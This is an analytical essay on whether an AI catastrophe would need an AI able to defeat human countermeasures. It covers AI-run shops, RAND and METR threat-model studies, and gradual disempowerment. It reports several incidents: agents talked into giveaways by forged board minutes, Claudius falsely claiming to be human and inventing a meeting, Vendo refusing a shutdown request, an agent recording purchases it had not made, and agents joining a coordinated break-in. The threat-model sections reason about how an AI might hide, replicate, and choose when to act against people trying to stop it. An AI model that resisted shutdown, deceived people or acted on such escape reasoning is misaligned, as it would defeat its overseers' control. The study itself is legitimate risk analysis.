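Selection also favours whatever leaves the most copies, which may have little to do with a particular goal. Suppose someone released 1,000 slightly different schedulers, let the managers delete as many as they could, and copied the survivors with small random changes. After many rounds, the schedulers would probably be very hard to delete, but they might also have stopped scheduling, since a copy that spent no time on production would survive just as well. Someone could select for production too, by copying only schedulers that kept the factory running, but that person would then be choosing the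 goal and judging the results. Pathogens therefore show that survival doesn't require problem-solving competence. They are much weaker evidence that a year of factory production doesn't require it, although they support Soares's concession that a vast amount of trial and error can sometimes replace a reasoner.

### A shop in an office kitchen

General-purpose agents have a much shorter record outside tests. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, called Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted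 as its wholesaler.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent did show some of the breadth expected of a general system. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and started taking advance orders for unusual products when another employee suggested it. But it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also missed an easy profit when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

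Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When a customer pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It had understood the problem and had a good solution, but persistence also requires an agent to remember its solutions and apply them.

Claudius also recovered from one problem without understanding it. On 31 March, it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. By the next morning, it was claiming to be a person and promising to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an invented meeting with the team, where it had supposedly learned that someone had changed it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, it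 went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how it ended. As with the Butter-Bench robot that drifted around a corner towards the kitchen, the recovery is poor evidence that the agent could deal with a similar problem next time.

### More rules, fewer losses

The shop did better in its second phase. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, changed the instructions, and added tools for tracking customers, comparing suppliers and setting reminders. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare.

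Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite Cash's management. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they had many of the same weaknesses. Taking a vote among several samples fails for a similar reason when they all start from the same false reading.

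A requirement to follow procedures was among the most useful changes. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, instead of immediately offering a low price and fast delivery. Its prices rose and its delivery times grew longer, but they became realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to an organisation's memory, because they prevent employees from repeating common mistakes. The improvement came from giving a general agent a written rule for a situation that its makers expected, as fixed controllers already have. The agent still had to find suppliers and interpret requests, tasks that no such rule could have covered.

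It is unclear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and its employees were growing tired of asking for discounts. Claudius also had no direct access to payments, so a person always checked its purchases.

Claudius remained vulnerable to people who set out to mislead it. In a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and later suggested "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected head of the business, and the people overseeing the project had to intervene. Another time, both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Anthropic reports that the agents needed a lot of human help,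 both to stock the shelves and to get out of situations like these.

### Three weeks with journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article that To Vima reprinted. The first version was strict about its rules while only a few colleagues were in the chat, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One sent more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything would be free for a day. Another claimed that Claudius had broken a newspaper rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

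The second version, with Seymour Cash in charge, stopped the giveaway and refused requests for lower prices. The same journalist who had tried the Soviet story then produced a document stating that the business existed to bring joy to the staff, along with fake minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything became free again.

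These journalists found Claudius's weaknesses much as Wang and colleagues' programs found KataGo's, but without a training run. They used the ability that makes a general agent useful, which is to read a document it has never seen and change its plans accordingly. A scheduler can't read board minutes, so no one could have misled it with false ones. General systems can respond to opposition in more ways than narrow ones can, but their opponents also have more ways to influence them.

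Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its priorities because its context window had filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions available to customers, and elsewhere it blamed many of Claudius's bad decisions on training to be helpful. The trial can't show whether the agent failed to recognise the false minutes, which would mean it lacked a kind of competence, or recognised them but accepted them because it was trained to be helpful. In the second case, different training might make it a much tougher shopkeeper without making it any more intelligent.

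By June 2026, an Andon Labs agent was harder to trick. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. One of them sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that mentioned senior staff, and Vendo rejected it. But Vendo couldn't keep up with dozens of simultaneous requests, which came closer to defeating it than the forgery did, though nobody had intended that. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived barely in time.

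A journalist also asked Vendo to terminate itself and return control to a human, and it refused. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, mentioned a "self-preservation instinct" in connection with the refusal. A more ordinary explanation is that the request came from a customer in a group that was visibly trying to trick the agent, and an agent has to refuse such requests to keep a shop open. A more useful test would compare Vendo's responses to the same instruction from a customer and from someone at Andon Labs with the authority to shut it down. An agent can be both persistent and controllable only if it can tell these people apart, and the false board minutes show how difficult that can be.

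### A store and a café

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in 2026. On 10 April it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the products and the interior design, advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two people. It did not schedule anyone for the opening, but persuaded one of the new employees to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). In this case a general agent failed to anticipate an obvious problem but recovered by asking a person for help.

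Luna's owners and staff gave it other help. Andon Labs signed the lease and assisted with permits, and Moneywise reports that the company still approves significant purchases. In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee, which *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) treats partly as publicity for Andon Labs. By September, Luna's original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent would come to $37,500, and new shops often take time to find customers, so even a good manager might have lost much of the money if the budget had to cover rent. But SFGate's reporter found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and its stock an odd mixture of gifts, which suggests that the rent was not the only problem.

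The employees also correct Luna's mistakes by ignoring some of its instructions. In photographs of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. The clerk calls Luna a decent manager, but says it is almost as if he were running the store while an AI worked through a checklist. If he is right, he does much of the work of keeping the store going.

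Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food and outdoor seating, and set up accounts with wholesalers. No café scheduler could have done such varied tasks. But Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, as Daily Sabah reports, and sometimes missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The café sold a little over $5,700 worth of goods in its first weeks, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Andon Labs thinks Mona placed some of the strange orders because its earlier orders no longer fitted in its context window. If so, the cause was a memory limit, as it was for the factory agent that forgot in autumn what it had ordered in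 spring.

Two of Mona's mistakes began as attempts to solve a problem. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's own account of them. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Canned tomatoes last longer, so they solved the problem Mona had identified, but they were wrong for the sandwiches. As with the fire engine's pump, finding an idea was easier than checking whether it would work.

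Petersson is more optimistic. He told Fortune that the vending machine at Anthropic did so well after six months that it "started to become a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better. He also said that the agents perform best in simple operations, and that the café and store are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. What happened in the shops supports that distinction. His claim of near-human performance therefore applies to the business with the fewest kinds of disruption.

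### When researchers step in

OpenAI's agents do more valuable work and have more expert help. In September 2026, the company said it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's figures, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

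The company also reports that its agents completed 35% of such tasks by themselves. If both figures refer to the same tasks, that 35% is less than half of all the successes, so the agents must have completed more than 70% of the tasks in total. Human intervention would then have at least doubled the number of successes. But a simple count of interventions gives a one-word answer the same weight as the discovery of a mistake that would have ruined the work.

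An agent that needs a little help to finish a day's work may be very useful to an employer. An agent that wanted to act against its employer would have to do without that help or ask for it without revealing what it was doing, so high success rates among supervised agents can't show how well the same agents would persist alone. In July 2026, however, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately took part in a coordinated break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's investigation.

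### Five shops and no control group

The record of AI-run businesses is smaller than the news coverage suggests. Andon Labs helped set up Anthropic's shops, the newsroom machine, Vendo, the San Francisco store and the Stockholm café. A fault in its software, such as poor memory handling, could affect all of them, so they aren't independent tests of what general-purpose agents can do.

The people who reported the results also had their own interests. Anthropic sells the model that ran its shop, and Andon Labs now offers other companies a platform for running businesses with agents. Both had reasons to leave out failures, so their reports are more credible about failures than about successes. Journalists have the opposite incentive, because a strange failure, such as the live fish, makes a better story than a month of correct orders. Waymo supplied both the count of its cars' successful crossings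 and the explanation for the failures.

None of the businesses had a comparison that would separate the agent's ability from the difficulty of the job. A human shopkeeper might also have lost money in an office with free drinks next to the shop, and a human manager might have struggled with the same store on the same street. Another useful comparison would be a simple program that reordered any snack when fewer than five were left and charged 50% more than the snack had cost. A journalist could not have talked this program out of its rules by telling it that it was a Soviet vending machine, but the program would never have found the Dutch chocolate milk.

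## Scenario studies of what a catastrophe would require

To operate without human help, an AI would have to do the work of the people who stocked Claudius's shelves, freed the stalled taxis and patched Remote Agent, while other people tried to stop it. Researchers have no such system to test, so they assume a hostile or uncontrolled AI, describe a way it might cause a catastrophe, and ask what it would need at each step.

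Scenario studies are good at finding what a plan depends on. If a plan relies on a power station, someone or something has to keep the station running, however clever the planner is. But these studies can't show how often such a plan would succeed, or how often an AI would try it. Finding more scenarios doesn't make a catastrophe more likely, and an analyst who finds none may have overlooked one.

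Multiplying the probabilities of the individual requirements for a catastrophe isn't enough to find the probability that one system meets them all, because the requirements may not be independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires three abilities, and each has a 50% chance of appearing in some AI by a certain date. If the abilities arise independently, the chance that one system has all three is at most one in eight. If a single advance in general problem-solving would supply all three, the chance is 50%.

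### Four requirements for extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led the best-known study of this kind, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). As he explains in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They defined extinction as the death of every human, so the collapse of society was not enough.

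The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are too numerous and too widely scattered. They could not rule out extinction by pandemic, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI would therefore have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. The team considered extreme heating a true extinction threat, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

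From these scenarios, the team identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

They concluded that an AI would fail without all four. Vermeer also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

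Not all of these require problem-solving competence. Having an objective isn't an ability, and people might give an AI control of a physical system. One route to nuclear war in the study starts with a government deliberately including AI models in its decisions about nuclear weapons. Persuasion and concealment do require competence, because they are ways of dealing with countermeasures, and so does operating without human maintainers, because the AI has to deal with failures. An AI attempting to cause extinction would have to deal with both for a long time, since it would have to keep going after society had begun to collapse. The Sociable quotes the study's judgement that the infrastructure AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

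Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The requirement that an AI have extinction as an objective is only partly reassuring, though, because if Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, an AI might adopt that objective as a means to another goal, such as keeping factories producing forever without interference.

### Control first, extinction later

About a month later, the Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), which argues that conquerors seldom kill all their opponents because they don't need to. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI might also take control by manipulating what people believe, or by stealing money and hiring them. The Observatory argues that once an AI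 was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan.

This would make it much easier for an AI to meet RAND's requirement of operating without maintainers. People under the AI's control could keep running power stations for decades while it learned to replace them. In a comment below the article, a defender of this view says the AI would have billions of years.

But the AI has unlimited time only if it stays in control. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people regain control, or that something breaks which neither the AI nor the people working for it can repair. The AI then has only about one chance in 23,000 of staying in control for a thousand years. To last indefinitely, it must bring the annual risk close to zero, by getting better at handling disruptions or by leaving its opponents too weak to cause any. The German occupation of the Netherlands lasted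 five years, until armies from outside defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside army, but its equipment would still break down.

The historical example is good evidence that a small amount of violence can bring about surrender. But the winners were people, as with von Wendt's companies, so it is much weaker evidence about which abilities an AI would need to run a country afterwards.

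One commenter objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the criterion, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but the study still doesn't show that the danger is small, because permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived. The Observatory acknowledges that its own scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

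### Testing the supply chain

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published an argument about how soon an AI could do without people. It responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, in which losing a conflict with a powerful AI is at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would probably lose too in that case, because it would still depend on human workers. Power stations need staff and spare parts, and the parts come from factories that also need staff. AI processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key companies at each stage, in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, and engineers learn it from one another on the job.

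A sufficiently capable AI might work all this out by itself, but it couldn't be confident of succeeding until it had tried. Even if it were 99% reliable at each step, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting 500 unfamiliar steps right the first time. It could correct its mistakes only while its existing equipment lasted.

If existing processors fail at a constant rate, with an average life of six years, and the AI can manage with 1% of them, enough would last for $6\ln 100$, or about 28 years. But the processors also need electricity, so the AI's deadline depends on whichever dependency fails first. If the grid needs a replacement part next month, the AI has to get it by then.

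Better robots would solve only part of the problem. A September 2025 RAND paper warned that millions of robots could be a software update away from serving as bodies for hostile AI, although existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk. But AI Impacts points out that most people have hands good enough for semiconductor work and still have to learn how to do it. The robots described earlier had not yet attempted all the cables in a computer case, so they would have a great deal to learn.

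The AI could practise living without people first, but people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Two of RAND's requirements therefore conflict, since preparing more thoroughly to live without people makes it harder for the AI to hide.

Whether the AI acts now or tests its plans first depends on how likely it thinks discovery is. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving without people if it acts now, and a 90% chance if it tests everything first. If people discover and stop the tests with probability $d$, waiting gives it a chance of $0.9(1-d)$, which is better than acting now unless $d$ is above about 89%. An AI that has time to wait therefore has good reason to wait, but one that expects people to discover it or switch it off next week may prefer to act now. The AI that waits must anticipate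 a great deal, because it has to identify every essential dependency before it does anything irreversible.

AI Impacts says an AI might be able to persuade or force the people with the relevant skills to work for it until it had learned enough. But those people are numerous and live in many countries, so winning all of them over is harder than influencing a small group the AI has selected. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize control. An AI could still destroy people and itself together, as people do in murder-suicides.

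A commenter on the post objects that its author never seriously tried to solve the problems from the AI's side, and so missed obvious ways to reduce them. The calculation about processors supports this objection, since a large surplus of equipment could keep the AI running for decades if it had power. The AI's tests also might not look suspicious, because if companies automate chip factories and power stations to save money, it could gain the necessary experience through ordinary business. The post's argument is strong against the idea that an AI in today's economy could kill everyone at once without endangering itself, but it weakens as people automate more of the supply chain.

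### Stopping an AI that has already spread

Vermeer examined the defenders' options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumed an extremely dangerous AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and that might be able to function without human maintainers. He considered three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system. He concluded that none of them was likely to be reliable.

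Much of the AI's protection from the first two measures would come from things that people had built for other reasons. Ordinary buildings weaken an electromagnetic pulse, so many computers might survive one without any preparation by the AI. The internet has many redundant connections, so the AI might find another route after a partial shutdown. Like the factory with two of every pump, the AI could persist through disruptions because somebody else had prepared for them.

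To restore itself after a pulse, the AI would need backups in places the pulse didn't reach, and it or someone else would have to have put them there beforehand. To find a new route through a damaged network, it would need to recover from the damage more than anticipate it. In either case, the defenders might harm themselves more than the AI, because people also need electricity and communications. Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and that people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

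Vermeer's third option is for humans to use tools with a narrow purpose and little or no agency against the rogue AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and another would find and delete copies of it. These tools will fail if narrow systems can't cope with an intelligent opponent. Vermeer thinks the first kind would have to keep changing itself to get around the AI's defences, as bacteria do to survive drugs. He doubts that the second kind could be powerful enough to win and still remain under human control. Even a built-in off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find it.

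The defenders would have a large advantage because they could give their tools entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to take its computing power from many separate machines while people tried to keep it out. A less capable system with far more resources might win, so the outcome would be weak evidence of which side was better at solving problems.

Vermeer suggests using several measures together, though he warns that even this might not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that three measures each have an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is then 66%. But if the AI has a hidden backup that would survive all three, the measures tend to fail together, and adding the second and third may hardly help.

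Vermeer excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that would need lengthy coordination with other countries. He expects local measures to be better where authorities can identify specific targets, so his pessimism applies mainly to an AI that has already spread. To spread, the AI would have to foresee that people might stop it and act before they did, like the factory agent that leaves a copy of itself elsewhere before September. Once it had spread, it might need to anticipate less. The assumption that it can run without maintainers is also a large one, since AI Impacts thinks this would be very hard to achieve in secret.

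### Officials against a scripted AI

RAND has also run an exercise in which participants played the senior advisers who meet to recommend a response to the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which was run four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each two-hour session had 11 to 14 participants, including current and former officials and analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

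They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

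The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, but they found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have entered.

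Many participants thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had spread so far. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could do it. They also asked for backup systems, secure communications and a plan written before the crisis. In Ashby's terms, they had too few responses and didn't know which disturbance they were facing.

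In the scenario, the agents gain a week because their opponents can't tell who attacked them. A clever AI might plan for such confusion, but the agents would benefit from it even if they hadn't planned for it, so an AI in their position would need less foresight. If the officials had already agreed with China on how to investigate an attack, the agents would have had to foresee that agreement and find a way around it.

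Human responses might also be hard for an AI to predict. In two of the sessions, participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines, and others feared civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover. An AI that had worked out what a government would do might be less prepared for thousands of civilians deciding for themselves which machines to destroy.

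However, the exercise can't show who would win. Its designers had decided in advance that the agents would spread, so nothing the participants recommended in the first half could prevent it. Smith and colleagues used the game to learn which information, abilities and plans officials would want, which is a reasonable use of a game about a poorly understood problem. RAND's exercise had real defenders facing a scripted attacker, whereas the AI Security Institute tested a real AI attacker on a simulated company network with no defenders.

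### Copies that pay their own way

Both RAND scenarios leave open how the agents spread. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR examined one possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. In their scenario, AI agents outside human control earn money, spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. They found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale if agents became capable enough. Vermeer cites their analysis as one source for the idea of an AI that copies itself across the internet.

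Whether such a population grows depends on its income and losses. Suppose each copy earns 20% more in a month than its computing costs, and spends the surplus on new copies. If people find and shut down 10% of the copies every month, the population grows by a factor of $1.2\times0.9=1.08$ a month and doubles in about nine months. If they shut down 20%, the factor is 0.96, and the population halves in about 17 months. A fairly small improvement in enforcement could therefore turn growth into decline, unless the agents responded to it.

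The Conficker worm ran on other people's computers without paying for them. Agents that have to pay for the computers they run on must find new income when somebody closes an account, so they need more problem-solving competence than the worm did. The Stockholm café's agent spent most of its budget within weeks, even with people helping it. Crime might be an easier source of income than running a café, but it would also attract investigators.

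In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute used a set of tests called RepliBench to test five models on separate parts of self-replication. The models succeeded at many parts but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves. The best performer was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the first version of Anthropic's office shop, so these results are now nearly as dated as METR's analysis.

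The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 reached a similar conclusion about the broader danger of humanity losing control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the report found that current systems were not capable of causing this. Axios lists five things AI would have to get much better at: planning autonomously over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown.

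This list omits surviving without people, which is consistent with the Observatory's point that an AI could take control long before it could replace its maintainers. Of the five abilities, time horizons come closest to measuring long-term planning, and agents have become much better at long software tasks since the report appeared. The other four depend largely on what people do to stop the agent. Access also depends on what people give the agent, since an AI that already runs a power station doesn't have to break into it.

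Axios also reports recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The break-in at Hugging Face was a serious warning about what agents can do together. But a successful attack doesn't show that the agents could pay for their own computing, stay hidden for months or recover after their developers acted against them.

### When nobody resists

An AI doesn't need to be good at overcoming resistance if nobody resists it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how this might happen. It argues that institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. People also create and pass on the culture they live in. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

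People would still have votes, property and legal rights, but these might give them less influence. A government that received most of its taxes from automated companies could ignore its citizens more safely than one that depended on taxing their wages. Those companies could use their money to influence laws, and AI systems could shape what citizens thought of the result. A firm or country that insisted on keeping people in charge might fall behind competitors that didn't. Each handover to AI could be sensible for whoever made it, but together the handovers could leave humanity without effective control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss could become irreversible and end in an existential catastrophe, even though no AI had planned it.

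The same thing could happen in the factory. In the first year, the managers let the agent order supplies. Later they let it choose contractors and set wages, and they don't replace the engineers who retire. Suppose they then discover that the agent is doing harm, and they value stopping the harm at 10. In the first year, they would have lost 2 by cutting the power, because the staff could have run the plant by hand. Now nobody knows how, and they would lose 20, so they leave the power on. The agent hasn't foreseen this decision or done anything to prevent a shutdown, and it may not even have a representation of the switch.

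RAND's four requirements don't apply here, because they concern a deliberate attempt to cause extinction. Nobody in the factory has a hostile objective, and the agent has nothing to hide and doesn't have to survive without people. The mechanics may go on repairing the pumps for years without any say in what the factory does. AI systems do depend on human work, as AI Impacts says, but doing necessary work doesn't automatically give people control. One engineer at a chip factory couldn't stop a harmful system by resigning, though thousands might if they agreed to act together and could afford to.

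This is the strongest case against the idea that a catastrophe requires an AI able to defeat human countermeasures. Competence is still needed, however. People will hand over most of their work only if AI does it better or more cheaply, and someone or something still has to deal with floods and seized pumps. One general-purpose system might do all this, but so might thousands of narrow ones, each responsible for a single job, with people doing whatever the systems can't. The losses and odd purchases at Andon Labs' shops suggest that AI systems were not yet good enough for owners to hand over even small businesses completely.

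People might also notice what was happening and take back control while the systems still obeyed them. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition and the declining importance of human labour would make this difficult, but it may still be possible, since societies have restricted profitable technologies before. Much of the resistance to such an attempt might come from other people, such as the owners of automated companies and the governments that taxed them. They could lobby, go to court and find ways around new laws. A narrow system defended by such people could survive determined opposition without solving any of the problems itself, as Conficker did while its creators were still sending it updates.
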